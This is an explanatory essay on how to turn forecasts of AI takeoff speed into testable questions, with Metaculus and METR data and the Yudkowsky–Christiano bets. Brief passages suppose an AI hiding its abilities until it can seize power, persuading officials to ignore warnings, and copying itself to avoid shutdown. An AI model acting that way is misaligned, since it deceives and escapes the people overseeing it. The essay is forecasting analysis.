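The biggest problem is timing. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that faster growth is an effect of more capable AI and may lag years behind it, since companies have to design products, build factories and win customers from established rivals. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 63 forecasters answered *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed, will the world* (2021) by estimating when world output would first rise 25% above its previous peak. Their median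 estimate was about four years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the middle half ranged from two years before it to almost 15 years after.

Kokotajlo cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and he thinks it could easily come before growth picks up. An AI might gain political control, or persuade officials to ignore the people warning about it, much faster than anyone could rebuild the world economy. He describes one future that counts as fast under Christiano's test, even though AI improves over several years with plenty of alarming incidents. Its products reach the economy so late that growth goes from 3% to 300% a year without stopping at 30%. In another future, which counts as slow, a government suddenly builds a human-level AI that outmanoeuvres its opponents. The AI costs $10,000 per hour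 of thought, which is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles over four years before growing faster.

Kokotajlo cites European empires as a precedent, since they dominated the oceans by 1700, long before world growth clearly accelerated. A commenter replied with population figures suggesting that growth in Europe was already unusual by then, and Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported him less than he had thought. His other reasons for expecting a delay don't depend on it.

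If Yudkowsky is right, the test would give no warning, and nobody would be alive afterwards to resolve the question in his favour. In his exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he expects growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. He is willing to predict that no four-year doubling will come before a one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counts as a one-year doubling.

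Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) turned Christiano's test into a question due to resolve in 2050, and forecasters gave "yes" a 57% chance. WilliamKiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020) was about whether any four-year doubling would occur before 2050, and forecasters gave that a 43% chance. Christiano's test can't resolve "yes" by 2050 without such a doubling, so if the deadline counts, the first probability should be no higher than the second. Perhaps forecasters ignored the deadline, or assumed that one kind of doubling or the other would happen. Adding a rule for how the question resolves if neither happens would remove the doubt.

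Kokotajlo prefers to define a slow takeoff by the features people care about in the period before the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures give warning and whether several projects are nearly tied for the lead. He admits this definition lacks precise resolution criteria, but he would rather work hard to sharpen a relevant definition than use a precise but irrelevant one. A forecaster can make it somewhat more precise by asking a separate question about each feature.

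### Milestones and slopes

Another test measures how long AI takes to get from one ability to another. The scenario *AI 2027* places a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence within months of one another. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises this as AI passing human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later and larger model from the same group, the AI Futures Project, defines an Automated Coder as the full automation of coding, and superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. With those definitions, "takeoff will be fast" can become "less than 12 months will separate the first Automated Coder from the first superintelligence".

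The gap between two capability milestones comes closest to measuring the length of takeoff itself, separately from its start date. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Lifland and colleagues, who forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Together, these forecasts imply a substantial chance that the gap is less than a year.

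The hard part is deciding when AI has reached a milestone. AI can be far better than people at chess and formal mathematics and still learn poorly from experience, so "virtually all cognitive tasks" needs a list of tasks and a pass mark. A company might also reach a milestone months before telling anyone. If judges can date each of two milestones only to within three months either way, and they measure a gap of six months, the true gap could be anything from zero to a year.

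A third test is whether the slope changes on a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. METR used one to estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Naam cites a rule of thumb from the research group Epoch AI that five points on Epoch's index correspond to a doubling in the length of task that AI can complete. A straight line on that index therefore represents exponential growth in task length, and doubling the slope halves the time each doubling takes.

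Analysts can get an answer from an index within months, while people still direct the research, but the answer depends on which models they include. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding newer internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The tests behind the index cover well-specified tasks, but research includes a lot of work that nobody has specified. A steeper slope could also come from more computing power, and it might last a year or a decade.

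| Test | What it captures | What it misses | When the answer arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year doubling of output before a one-year doubling | Effects on the whole economy, in public figures | Power that AI gains before the economy grows | Probably years after the abilities, and possibly never |
| Time between milestones | The length of takeoff | Uneven abilities and secret systems | When AI reaches the later milestone |
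| Slope of a capability index | An early change of pace | Untested work, and whether the new pace will last | Within months |

### The strength of the feedback loop

All three tests could detect a takeoff without revealing its cause. The usual explanation is that AI improves itself, and modellers test this by asking how strong the feedback loop is.

In his 1996 series, Yudkowsky assumed that each doubling would take half as long as the one before. A better model derives q, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before, from the returns to research. Software quality is how much useful work AI can do on a fixed stock of chips, and cumulative research input is all the research that people and AI have done so far. Let r be the number of times quality doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to its quality.

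1. To double quality, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. The next doubling of quality needs growth by the same factor from a larger total, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one.
3. AI now has twice the quality, so it does research twice as fast.
4. The next doubling therefore takes q = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

| r | New research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling (q) | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
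|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 1 times | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 53.5 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The speed of takeoff also depends on how long the first doubling takes, so a forecaster has to give both numbers. With r = 1.2, a thousandfold improvement takes more than six years if the first doubling takes a year, but just over one year if the first doubling takes two months.

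Sceptics often argue that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that they probably are. That alone does not rule out an explosion, because in this model ideas get harder to find at every value of r, including those that produce one. The model rules out an explosion only if each doubling of quality needs more than twice as much research as the last. Yudkowsky's halving is the opposite extreme, in which each doubling needs no more research than the one before.

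Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research. If cumulative research input has grown fourfold (two doublings) while software quality has grown eightfold (three doublings), then r is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. That gives a q of 0.79, so once AI does all the research, if one doubling of software quality takes six months, the next should take less than five. If it takes eight months, either r has fallen below 1 or another assumption of the model is wrong.

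One such assumption is that the stock of chips stays the same. But companies keep buying more, so progress can accelerate even if r is below 1, and an analyst who ignores the new chips will attribute too much of the progress to the software loop. Another assumption is that nothing else limits the speed of research. If a fifth of research time goes on experiments that AI can't shorten, even infinitely good AI can make research only five times faster. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* raises a similar problem with data. AI can generate and check its own practice problems in coding and mathematics, but many other skills may require evidence from the world.

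Research may also speed up by less than AI's quality does. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* reviews experiments in which adding more AI agents helped less and less with hard problems. Suppose doubling quality makes research only 1.41 times as fast instead of twice as fast. Then with r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 ÷ 1.41 = 1.26 times as long as the last, so there is no explosion. An explosion would require r to exceed 2.

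Finally, r may change. It could fall as researchers use up the easy ideas, or rise if AI discovers a better way of learning. Small changes in how difficulty grows can have a large effect. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing one parameter, which controls whether task lengths grow faster than exponentially, can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

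Naam states his scepticism as a claim about the loop. He calculates from current data that it would have to be roughly 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. An opponent can dispute his data or his calculation, and a better measurement could prove either side wrong.

### Indicators of automated research

A question about automated AI research needs something to measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators. One is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given score, which could supply the software half of an estimate of r. Others include test results on research tasks, staff surveys, the number of human researchers, how they spend their time, and which actions a company lets AI take without approval. Several concern oversight, such as how often errors in AI's work get past human reviewers.

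Perhaps the most useful experiment for takeoff compares how teams of people, AI alone, and mixed teams of people and AI perform on the same research tasks. As long as mixed teams do best, humans are still adding something. A forecaster could predict that by the end of 2028, AI alone will do at least as well as mixed teams on most of a named set of tasks. Such experiments are expensive because someone has to recruit skilled researchers, and the result depends on how skilled they are and which tasks the organisers choose.

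Companies could more easily report what share of their research budget they spend on computing power rather than people. A rising share might mean that AI is replacing researchers, but the share would also rise if chips became more expensive. Headcount is ambiguous too, since a company may lay people off because it is short of money. Benchmarks are cheap to run, but companies may publish only good results, and models may have seen the answers in training. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the indicators together. They also suggest that companies give the most sensitive figures only to auditors or governments, who could then serve as judges.

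### Anthropic's "powerful AI by early 2027"

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It described systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and Amodei had written of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In November 2025 Greenblatt rewrote this as a claim that could fail. He reasoned that AI fitting the description should be able to do three things:

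- carry out AI research with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as human researchers would;
- do virtually all the remote work of any one research company or laboratory, in most scientific fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

He proposed that the prediction is clearly false if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. The abilities are the quantity, "virtually all" is the threshold, and July is a generous reading of "early 2027". He expects that employees of AI companies could judge the first ability fairly easily. The other two would take longer to settle, especially if a company didn't release its best system.

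The rule has gaps. If AI could do the first thing but not the others, the prediction would be neither clearly false nor clearly true. Greenblatt also names no event that would void the question, such as an agreed pause. He had to guess Anthropic's confidence because the company had written "we expect" in one place and "could emerge" in another, so he assumed a probability of about 50%. A single failed prediction wouldn't refute that estimate, but he thinks Anthropic should admit the failure and change its view.

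Greenblatt wanted evidence before July 2027, so he worked out what should happen before then. He started with the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI reaches this level in September 2027, and judged that the world of October 2025 matched the scenario's June 2025. The remaining 27 months of the scenario had to fit into the 17 months before March 2027, so he shortened each stage to about 60% of its length.

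| Date | Speedup of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Half of engineering tasks that take a person 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | | Virtually all research engineering |
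| February 2027 | | Virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | | "Powerful AI" |

A speedup of five here means AI is as valuable to the company as making all its research engineers five times faster at everything they do, including meetings. It doesn't mean AI improves five times faster. Greenblatt estimates that even a tenfold speedup of engineers might make AI progress only about 70% faster.

The Anthropic path is steep. Going from eight-hour tasks in March 2026 to 80-hour tasks in June takes 3.3 doublings in three months, or one every 27 days. In a reply on the forum copy of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt said he expected a doubling about every five and a half months. At that rate, AI would go from 1.5-hour tasks in October 2025 to roughly nine-hour tasks by December 2026. So he expected the end of 2026 to look like March 2026 on the Anthropic path,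 with engineers about 1.75 times faster.

He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%. Trends pointed to a later date, and he thought getting there by early 2027 would probably take an algorithmic breakthrough of a kind that comes about once a decade. He also expected a long tail of awkward skills to delay full automation, and quite possibly more than a year to pass between automating engineering and reaching powerful AI. He thought the best objection was that the trends were too short to trust, because AI had barely been able to do this kind of programming 18 months earlier. He gave a 15% chance that engineers would be more than ten times faster by the end of 2026.

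Greenblatt also said in advance how he would respond to the evidence. If the June milestones were met, he would raise his 6% to about 15%. If 2026 went as he expected, he would move his own forecasts slightly later, and he thought Anthropic should change its view dramatically. By his numbers, the June milestones were a weaker test than they look. If he gave them a 10% chance, for instance, then missing them should have lowered his forecast only from 6% to 5%. Such a small drop makes sense if the most likely route to powerful AI was a breakthrough that could still come after June.

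By November 2026 the evidence was hard to match to the table. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive, well above the fivefold speedup for September. On Greenblatt's path, AI should also have been finishing most months-long engineering tasks by September, but an Anthropic chart that Naam discussed that month showed no cases of AI completing research and development tasks autonomously. A judge would probably say that the September milestone had been met if they used the polls, but not if they used the chart.

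## How to find an observation on which two sides disagree

Greenblatt worked out on his own what Anthropic's forecast implied and where he expected something different. Two people who disagree about takeoff can do this together by looking for a crux, a question whose answer would change the mind of one or both of them. Each separately writes down what they expect over the next few years, with probabilities. They then compare lists and choose the question they disagree about most from those that will soon have an answer. Before anyone knows the answer, they record how much each possible answer would change their views.

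Suppose a believer gives fast takeoff an 80% chance and a gradualist gives it 20%. They agree that some observation is 50% likely if takeoff will be fast and 10% likely if it will be gradual. The believer should then give the observation a 42% chance (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%), and the gradualist 18%.

| | Probability of the observation | Belief in fast takeoff if it happens | Belief if it doesn't |
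|---|---|---|---|
| Believer, now at 80% | 42% | 95% | 69% |
| Gradualist, now at 20% | 18% | 56% | 12% |
| Gap, now 60 points | 24 points | 40 points | 57 points |

The gap will shrink to 50 points on average by the believer's probabilities, and to 54 by the gradualist's. Even this rather good question would close only a tenth to a sixth of the gap. Each person expects their own estimate to stay the same on average and the other's to move closer. If both gave the observation the same probability, neither could expect the gap to shrink, so they need to find an observation whose probability they disagree about.

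They also need a disagreement that is relevant to takeoff. If the believer gives a new chip an 80% chance of going on sale by June and the gradualist gives it 20%, the outcome may only show which of them is better informed about the chip industry.

People should write their lists separately because hearing someone else's number changes their own. When Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find a crux in 2021, Yudkowsky said that Christiano's 1% estimate for one event had probably moved his own considered view closer to 1%. He thought they should compare the estimates they had formed independently.

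### The 2021 conversations

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about takeoff in late 2021, mostly in an online chat. Christiano thought that before anyone built an AI able to transform the world, someone would build a slightly worse one that was still useful enough to attract customers and investment. He therefore expected the economy to speed up visibly before the most dangerous systems arrived, though *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts his probability of a fast takeoff at about one third.

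Yudkowsky expected no such warning. Even if AI improved smoothly, regulators could keep products such as self-driving cars off the roads for years, and an AI that planned to seize power could hide its abilities until it was ready. He also doubted that the improvement would be smooth where it mattered. Humans evolved from apes through a fairly small change in the brain, yet humans can build spacecraft and apes can't build even much simpler machines. Christiano replied that evolution hadn't selected apes for the ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies would try to make their systems useful at every stage.

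Yudkowsky had said that gradualists were surprised by AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and by the language model GPT-3. Christiano answered that neither had surprised him much, and that nobody could tell who had been surprised unless people stated their predictions beforehand. So he offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose. He said he would take Yudkowsky's views more seriously if Yudkowsky's forecasts proved about as good as his own where they differed.

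The offer was hard to take up because Yudkowsky's main short-term belief was that the future is difficult to predict. He thought that endpoints are often easier to foresee than the path to them. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher in the chat, suggested that they choose a basket of AI performance trends and bet on how many would break upwards within two or three years. Yudkowsky worried that he and Christiano would both extend the existing trends, each believing that his own theory was the one that fitted ordinary events. They also discussed several other possible bets.

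| Candidate | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Why it didn't become a bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output doubles within four years before the world ends | Very unlikely | Likely | Yudkowsky could win only as the world was ending |
| Someone spends $10 trillion training one AI model | More likely if Christiano is right | Not until after the main danger from AI has passed | Neither expected it soon |
| Fairly good programmers earn $10 million a year | More likely if Christiano is right | Never expected many to | Yudkowsky had guessed wrongly what Christiano would predict |
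| Machine translation suddenly becomes far more valuable | Sudden leaps in ability wouldn't surprise him | Its value will mostly grow by less than threefold a year | Yudkowsky had no firm view about revenue |
| A clever idea helps more than quadrupling computing power | Will keep happening | Increasingly rare as the field grows | They had no agreed way to measure it |
| AI proves the Riemann hypothesis before world growth reaches 7% a year | 40–65% that AI proves it before the world ends | About one third | Neither saw it as a clear sign that the other was right |

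The fifth candidate came closest to the real disagreement. By Christiano's rough estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had improved translation as much as using about 100 times the computing power for English into German, and about ten times for English into French. He didn't expect gains that large again in areas where many people were already working, but Yudkowsky did. To test this, they would have had to agree on how to count the work behind an idea. If a hundred start-ups look for a better method and one finds it, the count could include one company's work or all hundred companies' work. They would also have had to agree on whether to judge the idea by its first demonstration or after two years of refinement.

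Christiano pointed out that they could use five surprising events instead of a single dramatic question, choosing events that Yudkowsky thought were each 20% likely and Christiano thought were each 5% likely. If the events were unrelated and none happened, the likelihood ratio would be (0.95 ÷ 0.80)^5, or about 2.4 in Christiano's favour. If exactly one happened, it would be about 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. This method would have suited a disagreement about how often the world is surprising, but they never collected the five events.

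### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky found one question about mathematics on which they disagreed. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six very hard problems to the best school pupils from each country, and about 8% of contestants win gold. Christiano first put the chance that an AI would reach gold level by the end of 2025 at under 4%. After someone mentioned that forecasters on Metaculus gave it about 8%, Yudkowsky said the chance was at least 16%.

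Christiano then looked through past papers and found that solving four of the six problems had been enough for gold more often than he remembered. He raised his figure to 8%, and kept 4% for a separate prediction that an AI would solve the hardest problem. The likelihood ratio for a gold fell from four to two in under a week, without any news about AI.

Christiano published the terms of the bet in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The AI had to be built before the contest and work within the contestants' time limits. No money was at stake. If an AI won gold by 2025, Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit, a doubling of the odds in his favour. If none did, Christiano would get about an eighth of a bit, because the 92% probability he gave that outcome was only slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

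The terms were still ambiguous. Yudkowsky had said the ability would exist "by end of 2025", whereas Christiano meant a system that existed before the July 2025 contest. In a note on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, written before that contest, Christiano said he would have given the looser version about 10%. He also ruled out partial credit and said that a company could not make a hundred full attempts and report only the best.

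In July 2025, Luong and Lockhart announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind's model had solved five of the six problems within the time limit. The Olympiad's graders gave it 35 out of 42 points, exactly enough for gold, but they checked only the answers, not how the company had produced them. OpenAI reported the same score but had not officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Christiano accepted that the answer was yes.

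Neither model solved problem 6, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). That fits Christiano's forecast of a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, but it doesn't count in his favor against Yudkowsky, who had never given a probability for it.

Both men thought a gold medal was unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so the gold favoured Yudkowsky's forecast by two to one. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally trustworthy would raise their confidence in Yudkowsky's from 50% to 67%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 84 to 92, and the same person's confidence in Yudkowsky's forecast would have dropped only to 48%.

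### Did the bet bear on takeoff?

The 67% is about whose Olympiad forecast to trust, not how likely a gold medal was under the fast and gradual views of takeoff.

Christiano wrote in advance that a gold might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, since it would suggest that progress depended more on where people put engineering effort than on steadily building larger models. He gave the gold an 8% chance, which implies he thought it about 13% likely if takeoff would be fast and 6% likely if it would not. By the same figures, a failure should have lowered his 30% only to about 28%.

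But he also listed many things the question didn't test. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so the result could not show which of them understood intelligence better. There was hardly any trend to extrapolate. Few people had worked on the problem, so a sudden success would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, and theorem proving made too little money to test his claims about investment. All of these issues are closer to the dispute over takeoff than school mathematics is, so a result that tested none of them hardly seems to justify going from 30% to 50%.

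Other people had reasons unrelated to takeoff for expecting a gold. Christiano guessed that most deep learning researchers would put the probability above 16%. One commenter who sided with Yudkowsky thought his own reasons were probably different from Yudkowsky's. If a gold was 13% likely on the fast view and 11% likely on the gradual view, it should raise an undecided person's confidence in the fast view only from 50% to 54%. Another commenter would have multiplied the odds by just 1.05, because neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had studied the question for long. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much.

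Christiano's explanation of his mistake supports the smaller figures. He had competed in the Olympiad himself, and he thought he had overestimated how hard his own subject would be for a machine, as experts often do. He added that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the question on which they disagreed most. This is a weakness of the procedure, since a search for the widest gap will often turn up a question on which one person has made an error. They could have guarded against it by asking several other gradualists for their forecasts. The gap would more probably have come from gradualism if the others had also said 8%, and from Christiano himself if they had said 20%.

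The question also didn't specify how an AI might win. Christiano thought the main risk to his forecast was a traditional theorem-proving program in a year with easy problems. He thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard, less formulaic problems, but general-purpose language models won gold. Shortly before the contest, he wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected, which is a surprise but not an enormous one.

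Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that AI systems had been performing at about this level before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and that Google's model had solved a medium-hard problem from the US Olympiad in May. Prices on prediction markets had still implied that an AI gold medal was unlikely that year, so many people did learn something about AI's mathematical ability from the result, but much less about the speed of takeoff.

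One of the rejected candidates now has an answer too. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, as Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reported. World output had not yet grown by 7% a year for any sustained period. Dividing Yudkowsky's 40–65% by Christiano's one third gives a factor of between 1.2 and 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. The comparison is rough because Yudkowsky's figure was for a proof before the world ends.

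Yudkowsky drew a much stronger conclusion from the proof. Zvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that people had named it in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". But in 2021 he had declined to insist on this bet because he suspected that the methods of the time might be unusually good at such a problem while still far from general intelligence. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises a similar doubt, that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding. Yudkowsky's later conclusion would be easier to assess if the two men had written down in 2021 how much a proof should change their views.

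### Twenty-two people look for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute organised a more systematic search, published as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants disagreed about the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning roughly human extinction or something comparably bad. This question differs from the speed of takeoff, but the difficulty of finding a test is much the same.

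Eleven of the 22 participants were AI specialists who were worried about AI. The other eleven were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The worried group's median probability fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

The participants proposed questions that would have an answer by 2030, and estimated how each answer would change their forecasts. One of the best questions was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers expected the answer to close, on average, about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. That is 5% of the disagreement, a smaller share than the question in the invented example would close.

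The starting probabilities help explain why. To move a sceptic from 0.12% to the worried group's 20%, an observation would have to be about 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Few events before 2030 could be that informative. Suppose both groups accepted that some alarming result was ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming. The sceptics would rise to 1.2% and the worried group to 71%, so the gap would grow from 20 points to 70 despite their agreement about the evidence. An equally strong reassuring result would lower the worried group to about 2% and close most of the gap.

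Better questions might have helped, but the participants were not simply misunderstanding one another, and little of their disagreement was about what would happen by 2030. When the organisers asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, including very low well-being and large falls in population, the medians were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of the disagreement may therefore have been about how soon AI could do such damage. A question about the pace of AI research might test that more directly than one about catastrophe.

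### Betting on the end of the world

Bets are meant to discourage exaggeration, but an ordinary bet can't do this when one side predicts a catastrophe. Suppose a pessimist gives human extinction by 2030 a 50% chance, and an optimist offers to pay $900 if it happens in return for $100 if it doesn't. The odds are very favorable by the pessimist's own probabilities, but if extinction happens, nobody will be alive to collect the $900. The pessimist can only lose money, so refusing the bet is not a sign of insincerity.

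One way around this is to settle the bet when catastrophe looks imminent. In a comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano proposed a bet on whether automation would make the economy grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. He put the chance at 25%. Yudkowsky would win as soon as the end of the world seemed too close for four such years to happen first, for example if growth jumped to 50% after a year below 10%. Christiano disliked these terms because the conditions were somewhat arbitrary and Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending, which would leave him very little time to enjoy the money.

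The other way is for the optimist to pay first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. Because Caplan paid first, Yudkowsky could spend the money before the world ended, if he turned out to be right.

This repairs the incentive, but it also turns the bet into a loan. Doubling in 13 years is the same as interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. Suppose that, leaving catastrophe aside, someone would borrow at no more than 5%, which means repaying $189 for $100 today. They would gain by accepting Caplan's terms if they thought the chance of catastrophe was more than about 6%. Accepting therefore shows some worry about AI, but a mild pessimist and someone almost certain of doom would both accept. If the repayment were $400, only a person who thought catastrophe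 at least 53% likely should agree. And a pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 5% should do that instead of taking either bet, since the bank loan would also go unrepaid if the world ended.

The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to have the money in 13 years, after being encouraged to spend it. This hardly matters for a $100 bet between two well-known people. For a sum large enough that losing it would hurt, the optimist would want security, such as cash held by a third party. But the pessimist couldn't spend that cash before 2030, which removes the advantage of being paid first.

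## How to measure whether AI is speeding up its own development

People can settle a bet on the pace of AI research long before any catastrophe. But "AI is speeding up its own development" combines three claims: that AI progress has accelerated, that AI caused the acceleration, and that the acceleration will sustain itself. A company that doubles its research staff may progress faster without any help from AI. If AI makes research twice as fast and nothing else changes, AI has caused an acceleration, but progress then continues at the new pace without speeding up further.

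The most detailed evidence on all three claims is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's staff worked inside Anthropic with access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and headcount, and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

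### Has progress accelerated?

METR used the slope of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. For example, if the models used to gain 10 points a year, they would now gain 19.

Press accounts differ about the plausible range of acceleration because METR gave several. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the statistical uncertainty in one estimate of the slope. When METR varied its method of analysis, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that an acceleration of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. The range from 1.3 to 3 is the best one to use in arguments about takeoff because it describes how fast the models are improving, not just the slope of one index.

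The ratio also depends on how fast Anthropic was progressing before. METR warns that the company's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 13 points a year instead of 10, 19 points a year is a speedup of only 1.5 times. When METR included models from all developers, it found a speedup of 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

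Combining companies' figures can also make growth seem to accelerate when no single company's growth has. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows this with revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increases, the total's growth rate rises, even if each company's growth rate stays the same.

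Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used a stricter method. Epoch took four measures of AI ability and fitted eight curves to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. A flexible curve can match past scores closely and still predict badly, so Epoch fitted each curve to only the early data and checked how well it predicted the next six months. Epoch then added one more observation and repeated the test.

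On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. On the fourth measure, a programming benchmark called WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch suggests that recent training methods may not improve scores on this benchmark, because models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which may be too little data to reveal a change. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers.

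Epoch AI dated the change in its own index to April 2024, after which the best score rose 90% faster. That is almost the same as METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic, but it describes an earlier event with a different cause. Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025, so METR's baseline for the company includes almost a year of the older, slower progress. Some of the speedup METR measured could therefore be Anthropic catching up with a change that had already happened elsewhere.

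OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a short piece of text, in an enormous collection of documents, before it is trained to be helpful or to reason. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the loss of its models on the company's own code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results in 2026. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and the 2026 model about 47%.

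In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from OpenAI's record that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown instead.

The baseline explains a lot of the difference between the figures of seven times and 1.9 times. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. In those years, OpenAI improved its models mainly through later stages of training, which this loss doesn't measure. So pretraining went from barely improving to improving quickly, while the models as a whole had been improving all along. Zvi also reports a worry that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text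 into tokens, and he reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts this, though OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI found only a small increase in pace when it used an index like Anthropic's.

| What was measured | Change of pace | Dated to | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|---|
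| Best score on Epoch's index | 1.9 times | April 2024 | Reasoning models |
| Index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times | October 2025 | By October 2026, mostly AI |
| Same analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 times | October 2025 | |
| Pretraining loss of OpenAI's models | About 7 times | Early 2026 | Mostly long-term research and computing power |

Progress has almost certainly accelerated on tasks whose answers are easy to check. It is much less clear whether it has accelerated as much on other tasks.

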